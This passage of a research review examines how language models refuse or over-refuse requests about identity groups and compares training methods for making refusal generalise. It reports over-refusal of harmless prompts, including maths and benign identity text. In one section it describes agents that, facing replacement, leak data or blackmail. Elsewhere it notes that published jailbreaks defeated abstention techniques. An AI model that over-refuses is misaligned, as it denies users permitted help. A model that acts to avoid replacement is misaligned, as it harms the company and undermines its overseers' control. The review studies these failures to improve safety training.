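In model A, harm multiplies the odds of refusal by about 170, and naming the Druze multiplies them by 2.6. In model B, harm multiplies the odds by 6, and naming the Druze multiplies them by about 73. Model B has learned something about harm, but it would probably comply with most attacks that describe the Druze without naming them.

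The harmless prompts should have the same form as the attacks. If the attacks ask for jokes and blog posts, so should the controls, or the tester may mistake a reaction to jokes for a reaction to the Druze. It also helps to include controls close to the subject of hatred, such as a request to explain why a slur offends people. A model that refuses only these is reacting to talk of hatred rather than to the name. Small differences need repeated runs to confirm. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) ran one model twice with matching settings, and 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refused to answered.

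Khorramrouz and Levy report no tests with harmless prompts, so the models' frequent refusals to attack Mexicans or Jews could reflect either recognition of harm or a reaction to the group's name. Among requests that a model refused for every group in an attribute, its refusals were longer on average when the target was men, which suggests that the name has at least a small effect on how models refuse.

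### How harmless words come to trigger refusal

Refusal examples don't mark which words justify refusing, so a model can come to associate harmless cues with refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* calls these cues "refusal triggers". For example, a request for help creating a video of fake customer testimonials contains "can you help me" and "create a video", which also occur in many innocent requests.

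To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from harmful training prompts and keep everything else. For example, it changed a request to steal documents from a locked filing cabinet into a request to retrieve them legally. GPT-4o then wrote versions that were progressively less similar to the original prompts. The researchers took a version of Llama 3 that initially refused very little and fine-tuned it either on refusals alone or on refusals mixed with helpful answers. They then measured how often it refused the harmless prompts.

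| Harmless prompt | Before training | Refusals alone | Refusals and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed, the rest kept | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same events in other words | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The model trained on refusals alone refused nearly everything, so we can learn little from it about particular cues. The last column is more informative because refusal fell as the prompts became less like the training examples, but part of that fall may come from the milder wording. In Llama 2, which Meta had already trained to refuse, refusals fell by a larger proportion before the extra training than after it. The researchers also found that, in Llama 2's internal activity, the harmless prompts it refused were closer to the triggers than those it answered.

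To fix this, they trained the model to answer the triggers. They paired harmless prompts of this kind with helpful answers and used the resulting 248 examples in place of about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The table shows the results for Llama 3.

| Share of prompts refused | Before training | With Alpaca | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala, ordinary user questions | 5% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
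| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| OR-Bench, hard harmless prompts | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful prompts | 14.3% | 98.6% | 92.1% |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal, though not to its original level, and made the model modestly less safe. Safety fell more under reinforcement learning, where the share of SORRY-Bench prompts that the model failed to refuse rose from 8.2% to 25.3%. When the researchers trained on the less similar versions instead, refusals on Koala rose to between 54.6% and 60.3%, about as high as with Alpaca.

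Specific trigger cues can explain only part of the mathematics result. The model trained with Alpaca refused nearly all the school math problems, which share almost nothing with requests for theft or fraud, so it seems to have learned to refuse very broadly. A test of group names would also need harmless prompts that name no group, to distinguish a reaction to the names from broad refusal.

The study doesn't test identity words, but a group's name fits its definition of a trigger. Removing the attack from "a joke demeaning Sikh men" leaves a joke and Sikh men. In this way, a name can also become the kind of shortcut that Lippl and Stachenfeld describe. By the same reasoning, the matched examples would be harmless requests about the groups that the refusal examples name. These could hardly cover all 8,711 targets on Khorramrouz and Levy's list, so the model's willingness to answer would have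 to generalize too. A model that has learned to answer harmless questions about Sikhs and about women may still refuse harmless questions about Sikh women.

### Over-refusal by group in the 2026 audit

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, an audit from May 2026, measured both kinds of error in 21 open models on four benchmarks. The largest, ToxiGen, has roughly 251,000 texts about 13 groups, and half of the texts are toxic. OR-Bench has about 81,000 prompts, nearly all of them harmless but worded like harmful ones. XSTest has 450 paired safe and unsafe prompts, and BOLD has 7,201 harmless sentence openings from Wikipedia. A language model labeled each answer as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer, and a second model checked the labels.

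On OR-Bench, models that refused more harmless prompts were no better at resisting harmful ones (the correlation between the two error rates was −0.03). Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter model from India, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 of the same size refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of the harmful ones, so a model can evidently resist harmful prompts without refusing many harmless ones.

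Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of all the harmless ToxiGen texts, but 11.5% of those about Latinos and 16.3% of those about Jewish people. This caution had no visible benefit for Jewish people, since the model gave unsafe answers to 0.19% of toxic texts about them, almost its highest rate for any group, though that is only about 19 answers.

Some of these refusals look like reactions to identity words alone, such as Llama 3's refusal to respond to someone who was proud of being Jewish. But ToxiGen's harmless texts are not matched across groups. If those about Jewish people mention persecution more often, a model could refuse them more often for that reason. The 16.3% is therefore good evidence that over-refusal differs between groups, but weaker evidence that the groups' names cause the difference.

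### Why the audit's adjusted gaps are so small

The audit also reports "toxicity-adjusted refusal gaps" of up to 1.16 percentage points in Llama 3 8B and 2.16 in Teuken, a European model. Brito and colleagues found a much larger gap, about 42 points, between two groups in GPT-4o mini. Most of the difference between these results arises because the two studies measured different things.

To correct for groups that appear more often in toxic prompts, the audit calculates the refusal rate a group would have if its prompts were toxic as often as those in the whole benchmark, and subtracts this from the observed rate. With t for the toxic share of prompts and r for the refusal rate, the gap for a group simplifies to

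gap = (t_group − t_all) × (r_toxic − r_harmless),

where both refusal rates are for prompts about that group.

The first factor depends only on the benchmark. ToxiGen is about half toxic for nearly every group, so the gap has to be small, however unequally a model treats people. For example, if 52% of a group's prompts are toxic, compared with 50% overall, and a model refuses 60% of the toxic ones and 10% of the harmless ones, the gap is 0.02 × 0.5, or one point. A model that refused every attack on Black people and none on disabled people would have a gap of zero for both groups if exactly half the prompts about each were toxic. The published gaps show how much the mix of prompts distorts the raw refusal rates. They don't measure inequality between groups. (The 2.16 is also hard to trace, since the audit's own breakdown by group has no gap above 0.88 for Teuken.)

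The audit's direct comparisons of unsafe answers also show small differences, but for a different reason. The better models rarely gave unsafe answers to plain toxic texts, which leaves little room for a difference in percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B answered unsafely for 0.20% of toxic texts about women and 0.04% of those about Muslims, a gap of 0.16 points but a ratio of five. Disguised prompts raise failure rates, which makes a similar relative gap much easier to see. For GPT-4o mini, the odds of resisting a disguised attack were between eight and nine times as high for Black targets as for people with mental disabilities.

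The ratio of five is fragile, however, because it compares about 19 unsafe answers with 4. The second judge also rated 1.12% of the model's ToxiGen answers unsafe overall, ten times the first judge's figure. The audit's conclusion that models protect disabled people least is also fragile. It clearly holds for Airavata, which answered 9.0% of toxic texts about mental disability unsafely, but the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 had its lowest rate of unsafe answers for that group.

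### Filters that react to identity words

Many AI services also pass text through a separate moderation filter, which can block a harmless answer even when the model doesn't refuse. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five such filters, including OpenAI's, Google's and one built on Anthropic's Claude. For each of nine groups, they divided the rate at which a filter wrongly flagged acceptable text about the group by its rate for all acceptable text. A ratio above 1 means the filter wrongly flags text about that group more often than average.

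On text typical of generative AI, which included many film and television plots, OpenAI's filter had a ratio of 5.05 for men. Claude's ratio was 2.96, meaning it flagged about a quarter of the acceptable text about men. These ratios may not reflect a reaction to the word "men", because many of the wrongly flagged plots were violent.

A second test provided a proper benign control by inserting different identity terms into identical short phrases. OpenAI's ratio was 0 for men, 3.59 for LGBT terms and 1.83 for terms such as "straight", so the terms themselves must have raised the flags. OpenAI had trained its filter on such phrases, which seems to have worked for every group except these two. The failure for "straight" suggests that the problem isn't only prejudice against minorities. Filters tended to flag both LGBT and straight content as sexual, disability-related content as self-harm, and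 content about non-Christian religions as hateful. A tester should therefore record the reason a model gives for refusing. If it refuses to write about a blind woman's career and mentions self-harm, it has probably reacted to an association with disability.

OpenAI's filter also returns a score, and flags a text only if the score reaches a threshold. On the identical phrases, its flag ratio for disability was 0, but the median score was 1.8 times the usual one, so the word raised the score without triggering a flag. A harmless phrase that named two such groups might reach the threshold, even though neither name would alone. Proebsting and colleagues tagged texts with several groups where appropriate, but their regressions give each group its own effect and include no interactions. They have published their data, so anyone could check whether naming two groups together has a different effect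 from their separate effects combined.

### Harmless prompts about combined identities

The additive rule can predict far more refusals when a harmless request names two groups than when it names one. No published study seems to have tested this with matched harmless prompts. The nearest evidence comes from prompts that assign an identity to the speaker instead of the target.

*Behavioral Coherence* (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to complete a survey about abortion in the role of 627 women. The model refused for 8% to 10% of them in each run. It refused for 8.1% of the white women and 75.0% of those whose race was "Other", and most often for women who combined several traits, such as being young, religious, less educated and not white. Some refusals mentioned minors, so age may explain much of this. We also can't tell from the rates for single traits whether the model refused for women with combined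 traits more often than the separate traits would predict.

Changing only the user's stated identity gives clearer evidence. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found 706 harmless prompts that a model completed for some users and refused for others, depending on how the users described themselves. The prompts included sentence openings about anarchism that had nothing to do with the user. Because the task wording stayed the same, the stated identity is the most likely cause of the differences, though random variation between answers may explain some of them.

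*LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025), however, reports that refusals varied more with the type of prompt than with the group. Models tended to refuse when asked to describe an individual, apologizing that they could not generalize from gender or sexual orientation. A tester who used only such prompts might wrongly conclude that a model was reacting to every group's name rather than to the task.

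### What a model's internal activity can show

Researchers can also look for recognition of harm inside an open model. Each layer of a language model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers, called activations. A concept often corresponds to a direction, which is a particular pattern of change in those numbers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that one such direction largely controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

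If attacks on Muslims and on Muslim women lead to refusal through the same direction, any difference in refusal between them probably arises earlier, in whatever activates that direction. We can't tell from the direction itself whether the harm or the group's name activated it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) qualifies the single-direction finding. It found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, with a shared core and some features specific to each kind. But these kinds include refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities, and they aren't divided by the group targeted.

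Separating the judgement of harm from refusal is more useful for diagnosis. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) identified a second direction, for harmfulness, besides the one for refusal. They asked models whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness direction generally changed the answer from no to yes, but strengthening the refusal direction generally did not. In their summary of the same title, they add that a model may internally judge a request harmless and still refuse it.

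A tester who can measure the harm signal could therefore distinguish cases that look the same from outside.

| What the model does | Strong harm signal | Weak harm signal |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses an attack | It recognizes the harm | It may be reacting to the name |
| Complies with an attack | It recognizes the harm but fails to refuse | It misses the harm |
| Refuses a harmless prompt | It mistakes the prompt for an attack, perhaps because of the name | The name or another cue may trigger refusal directly |

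Researchers usually find a harm direction by comparing a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. If the harmful prompts name minorities and the harmless ones don't, the direction will partly represent the names, and a strong harm signal may be the reaction to names that the tester wants to rule out. Both sets of prompts need to name the same groups equally often.

It is also unclear how closely the two signals are connected. Zhao and colleagues found that strengthening the harm signal made models refuse harmless requests. In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), even a very large increase in harm recognition did not trigger refusal. The studies used different prompts and methods, which may explain the conflict. Even so, a strong harm signal for attacks on Druze women would not guarantee that a model refuses them.

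*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) calculated a separate harm direction for each language in a multilingual model. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.90 between English and Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. The change that accompanied refusal came mostly in later layers and was almost unrelated to the harm direction. Repeating the calculation with attacks on different groups, instead of different languages, would directly test whether the model has a general notion of demeaning people. Similar directions for attacks on Muslims, women and Muslim women would support this, while very different ones would suggest that the model had learned about each target separately.

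Some evidence suggests that what a model learns in pretraining does not always affect what it refuses. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared the two in OLMo 3, whose developer publishes checkpoints from throughout training. By the end of pretraining, the model's representation of moral content was almost complete, but its refusal direction had only a weak precursor. He then transferred progressively larger parts of the moral content between matched requests. Larger transfers changed the model's moral judgements more, but its refusals hardly responded to anything beyond a single harm cue.

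If this holds for combined identities, a model could have learned from pretraining that a stereotype about Asian women is demeaning, classify it that way when asked, and still write a joke that uses it. That would give us less reason to expect pretraining to fill in the interaction terms missing from refusal data. However, the main experiment used only 42 pairs of requests and one model, and a less direct test suggested that refusal in Llama depends on broader moral content. Testers can check for this gap without access to activations by asking a model whether a request would demean Asian women and then sending the request itself in a new conversation.

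The training method also matters. In a September 2026 comparison, Nguyen and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways: imitation of refusals, imitation of reasoning followed by a decision, and ORPO, a form of preference training. In all three models, the refusal directions from plain imitation and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning. The methods also led to different rates of over-refusal. A diagnosis of one model may therefore not apply to another with a different training history, even if both started from the same base and learned from similar prompts.

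None of these activation studies compares single groups with combined identities. A first experiment could use the four cells from the additive test, with both harmful and harmless prompts in each, and record the harm signal, the refusal signal and the model's answer. If the harm signal were as strong for attacks on Muslim women as for attacks on Muslims, but the model refused the attacks on Muslim women less often, the failure would lie between recognition and refusal. More examples of what counts as an attack might then do little to fix it.

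## Choosing training that carries over

A developer who finds a gap in refusal can add combinations to the training data, change the training method, make the safety rules modular, or teach the model the reasons behind them. Adding data makes sense if the model fails to recognize attacks, but if it recognizes them and complies anyway, the developer probably needs to change which answers training rewards.

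### A data plan for three attributes

Suppose the developer wants refusal to cover three religions (Muslim, Jewish and Christian), three nationalities (Mexican, Chinese and Canadian) and three genders (women, men and non-binary people). Taking one group from each attribute gives 27 combinations. If the groups' contributions add up, training on a well-chosen set of 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 combinations can be enough for refusal to extend to the other 20. But a set that changes one attribute at a time from a single baseline pairs most groups with very few others. A Latin square, with religions as rows, nationalities as columns and each gender appearing once in every row and column, needs only nine combinations and pairs each group with every group from the other two attributes.

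| | Muslim | Jewish | Christian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | women | men | non-binary people |
| Chinese | men | non-binary people | women |
| Canadian | non-binary people | women | men |

The developer also needs to hold out some pairs for testing. Muslim women and Canadian men are a good choice, because a model that relies on a list of names would probably protect the first pair but not the second. Holding out a pair means removing every combination that contains it, so here the developer would remove Mexican Muslim women and Canadian Christian men from the square.

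The seven remaining combinations meet the minimum number but are not enough, because two sets of contributions can give the same results for all seven and different results for Mexican Muslim women. To check for this problem, the developer can write each combination as a row of zeros and ones and calculate the matrix's rank, which is the number of independent rows. The rank should be 7, but here it is 6. Removing the two combinations also removed four pairs that should have stayed in training, such as Mexican women and Christian men. Adding Mexican Muslim men, Mexican Jewish women, Chinese Christian men and Canadian Christian women restores all four pairs and raises the rank to 7.

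The 27 combinations now fall into three sets.

| Set | Combinations | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for training | 11 | Training |
| Absent from training, though every pair in them occurs there | 10 | Testing new triples |
| Containing Muslim women or Canadian men | 6 | Testing new pairs |

The developer also has to remove training prompts that name only "Muslim women", including harmless ones. If the developer removed only the attacks on Muslim women, the model could learn from the remaining prompts that this pair of identities signals a harmless request. The test would then understate how well the model generalizes.

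The square works for generic insults, which demean any target. It can't teach a model to refuse an attack that makes sense only against one pair, such as a stereotype about Chinese women, so the developer has to write those examples separately. If the same remark is harmless about Chinese men, the training set should include a helpful answer to that version. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse the remark whoever it is about. Attacks of this kind on Muslim women belong only in the test. If the model refuses generic insults to Muslim women but not these attacks, the developer will have to collect examples of them for each pair.

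Each attack also needs a benign control in the same form about the same target. With 200 attacks and 20 controls for each combination, a model that refuses whenever it sees a familiar name is right 91% of the time. With 200 controls, it is right only half the time, because the names no longer predict the answer. The set should also include some controls that name a single group and some that name no group.

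After the test, it makes sense to train the final model on every combination, including the held-out pairs. The test results give an idea of how this kind of training handles pairs that nobody listed, although they don't measure the final model itself. The plan takes little extra effort, but it is based on theory and on experiments with images, and refusal training may not behave the same way.

### Side effects of training on a combination

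Teaching a model to refuse one combination can change how it treats its parts. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, studied this with harmless topics, so that the models' earlier safety training would not affect the results. Their benchmark, SELECT, has 394 single concepts, such as rivers, and 156 combinations, such as drinking alcohol in parks. The concepts come from a knowledge graph, a database that records which things belong to which categories.

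For each topic, they made a model abstain, meaning it should decline questions about that topic. They measured how often it declined questions about the topic and about narrower topics within it, such as the Nile for rivers. They also measured its specificity, the share of questions about broader and neighbouring topics that it still answered.

The researchers compared five techniques: a plain instruction, an instruction with worked examples and reasoning, activation steering, supervised fine-tuning, and fine-tuning followed by DPO. Activation steering pushes the model's internal activity towards refusal when a prompt seems to concern the topic. The six models, all from 2024 or earlier, were two sizes of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The researchers tested only the two instruction techniques on the GPT models because the others need access to a model's internals.

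For single concepts, most techniques produced abstention rates above 80%, but the rate fell by an average of 19 points for narrower topics. When abstention failed to carry over, the models could usually still identify the narrower topic as part of the forbidden one, and got this wrong in only about 35% of cases when asked directly. Supervised fine-tuning lost only 7 points, but half of its abstention training questions were about narrower topics, so some of its advantage comes from training on such topics rather than from better generalization.

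For compositions, the pattern changed. The table gives averages for the four open models, which took all five techniques.

| Technique | Declines the composition | Declines narrower topics | Answers broader and neighbouring topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 74.5% | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Instruction with examples | 84.7% | 74.5% | 54.0% |
| Activation steering | 88.1% | 72.8% | 63.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.9% | 90.4% | 47.7% |
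| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 61.5% | 60.3% | 68.7% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the models refuse too often. Its specificity was 69.2% for single concepts but 47.7% for compositions, so the models declined more than half of the composition questions they should have answered. Some of these refusals are arguable, because a question about books about people could well concern novels about people. Activation steering had the best balance between abstaining from narrower topics and answering other questions. The plain instruction looks similar on average, but its results varied widely between models. The smaller Gemma declined 29.2% of questions about narrower topics, while Mistral declined 95.0% of them and most of the questions it should have answered.

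If refusal of attacks works this way, adding many attacks on Muslim women to the training data could make the model decline harmless requests about Muslims or women. This is a good reason to include controls for each identity as well as for the combination.

With each technique, Vasisht and colleagues told or trained a model to avoid a composition, such as drinking in parks, and then asked it about that same composition. The study therefore doesn't test whether a model that has learned about the parts of a composition can handle them combined. A version of SELECT could test this by training a model to decline questions about beer in parks, whisky in parks and beer in universities, while still answering ordinary questions about each drink and each place. The held-out test would be questions about whisky in universities.

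They recommend fine-tuning when abstention needs to spread to new kinds of harm, and more specific techniques such as activation steering for discrimination against a particular group. The second recommendation is questionable. Their techniques make a model avoid a subject, but a model should be able to discuss the Druze while refusing to demean them. A developer worried about groups missing from training also wants refusal to spread from one group to others. They do warn that a technique meant to block discussion of terrorism could also block questions about Islam.

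None of the five techniques worked well under new framings. In a small test on Llama 3.1 with 30 concepts, Vasisht and colleagues tried ten published jailbreaks and reported the worst result for each technique. Abstention fell to 67% for the instruction with examples, 23.3% for the plain instruction and almost zero for the other three. Training that carries over to narrower topics may therefore not help with new framings, so a developer has to test both.

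### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

Another option is to change what training rewards. In OpenAI's safe-completion method, Yuan and colleagues multiply an answer's helpfulness score by its safety score (each between 0 and 1). They count a refusal as helpful if it includes an explanation and a useful alternative, so training rewards it more than a bare refusal.

Suppose a user asks for a joke demeaning Muslim women. A demeaning joke might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0.9 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a refusal that offers a different joke might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

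But the model can only learn what the judge that scores its answers detects. If the judge only partly detects the insult and gives the demeaning joke 0.5 for safety, the joke scores 0.45 overall, far more than the bare refusal. A judge that misses more hatred of women than of other groups, as two of Wang and Song's four models did, would pass that bias on to the model. The developer should test the judge on matched attacks against single groups and combined identities before using it for training.

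Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping everything but the safety training the same. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, of which 13.65% concerned hate. The two versions were about equally safe on openly malicious requests overall, but the safe-completion version did noticeably better on hateful requests and slightly worse on those about illegal activity. Its safe answers to malicious requests were also more helpful, by over one point on a four-point scale.

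The gain on hateful requests is encouraging because it came from changing only the safety training. But the published results aren't broken down by target, so we can't tell whether the gain extended to unseen groups or combined identities. A reasoning model graded the answers, and the human reviewers who checked the overall findings saw only prompts about illegal activity. Testers should count harmful answers rather than refusals for models trained this way, because these models can answer safely without refusing.

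### Separate rules that work together

Some developers want different safety rules for different users, such as stricter ones for children. *MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and trains a few control tokens for each rule. A control token is a list of numbers that goes in front of the prompt like an extra word. To apply two rules, the developer puts both sets in front of the prompt.

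They tested five rules, covering addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex, on requests that ordinary models answer but that may be unsuitable for minors. Training teaches the model to refuse requests that fall under an active rule. For all other requests, it penalizes any change from the answer the model would have given without the tokens. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Correct refusals, one rule | Correct refusals, four rules | Over-refusal, one rule | Over-refusal, four rules |
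|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 76.7% | 44.5% | 10.2% | 13.9% |
| Preference training (ORPO) | 79.8% | 76.4% | 29.1% | 28.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.4% | 98.9% | 7.3% | 6.1% |
| MOSAIC, five tokens per rule | 99.8% | 100% | 4.3% | 1.8% |

MOSAIC refused nearly every request it should have and had the lowest over-refusal, with almost no loss on a general knowledge test. Over-refusal fell as the number of rules rose, but this may be partly due to how it was tested. When four of the five rules are active, only one rule's topic is still wrong to refuse, so a larger share of the requests that should be answered have nothing to do with any rule.

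Peng and colleagues trained the tokens in the same combinations that they later tested, so these results don't show that rules learned separately work together. Five rules can form 31 sets, so to keep training manageable, they fixed the amount of training data for each size of set. When they trained each rule's tokens separately and then joined them, refusal apparently fell to around 50% with two rules and 33% with three. Those rates would be expected if only one of the joined rules still worked, and Peng and colleagues report that one rule's tokens can suppress the others.

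Adding rules later worked well. When one or two rules were added to an initial two, without retraining all the existing ones, the larger model still refused at least 99.4% of the requests it should have. Over-refusal stayed below 3%.

Combining rules is also a different task from recognizing a combined identity. When the alcohol and betting rules are both active, the model should refuse a request about either topic. An attack on Muslim women has one target with two properties, and it may rely on a stereotype applied only to people with both. MOSAIC's rules concern topics, and the developer chooses among them according to the user, so the results provide little evidence about protecting the people a request attacks. A version with one set of tokens per protected group would be a list of names, and it would not cover the Druze unless somebody added them. A single rule against demeaning people,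 active for everyone, would make more sense, but the model would then have to learn the general notion of demeaning people in some other way.

### Teaching the reasons

Refusal examples alone may not determine whether a model learns a list of names or a general notion of demeaning people. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show that explanations can determine what a model learns from examples. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences. The first copy's documents gave affordability as the reason, and the second's gave a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical examples of the preferences. The first came to prefer affordable options in areas such as art and transport, and the second endorsed more pro-American political opinions.

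They also tried the method on a safety problem. An AI agent working for a company discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by causing harm, for example by leaking company data. The training examples of good behaviour were single conversational exchanges, but the test involved long tasks with software tools, so the method could work only if the training carried over to a very different setting. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions.

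| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the added training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Explanatory documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The documents may help less as the number of examples grows. With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them. But by then both versions had almost stopped taking harmful actions, so there was little room for a difference.

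Li and colleagues then compared three versions of a document with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, one added the reasons for each rule, and one instead added many detailed subrules, matched in length to the reasons. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, but reasons were better at preventing a model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, this error fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with subrules. In refusal training, subrules would correspond roughly to a longer list of protected groups, and reasons to an explanation of why demeaning people is wrong. The results support including both the list and the explanation.

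In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe similar findings from Anthropic's training. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations much like those in the test. Harmful behaviour, such as blackmail, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also reasoned about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

They then used a very different set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice. These matched the best result from the test-like examples with about 1/28 as much text. The quality of the answers mattered greatly. Harmful behaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

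Explanation may not account for all of the improvement. The instructions that produced the better answers also encouraged openness and respect for rules, so the answers differed in more than their reasoning. Both studies also concern agents' actions, and neither tests whether models refuse to attack groups. Wang and colleagues' work is closer to refusal. Their training on guideline-based reasoning greatly reduced unsafe answers under new framings, but they didn't vary the target.

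OpenAI is moving in a similar direction. In October 2026 it reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including harm minimization and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the aim as good judgement "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", which models need when they encounter an unseen group. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that the company is exploring new training methods to help models learn the values and will share results later. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

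Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Refusal data can have the same fault if they contain many crude insults to Muslims but no harder cases, such as demeaning jokes about Canadian men.

With few changes, Li and colleagues' cheese experiment could test whether reasons help refusal carry over. A developer could train one copy of a model on documents that explain why demeaning people for who they are is wrong, and another on documents that list protected groups. The developer would then train both copies on the same refusals and benign controls for the 11 training combinations. If reasons help, the first copy should refuse more attacks on Canadian men and on the Druze, provided neither is on the list, without refusing more harmless requests about them.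 A third copy, trained only on the 11 combinations, would show how much refusal carries over without the documents.
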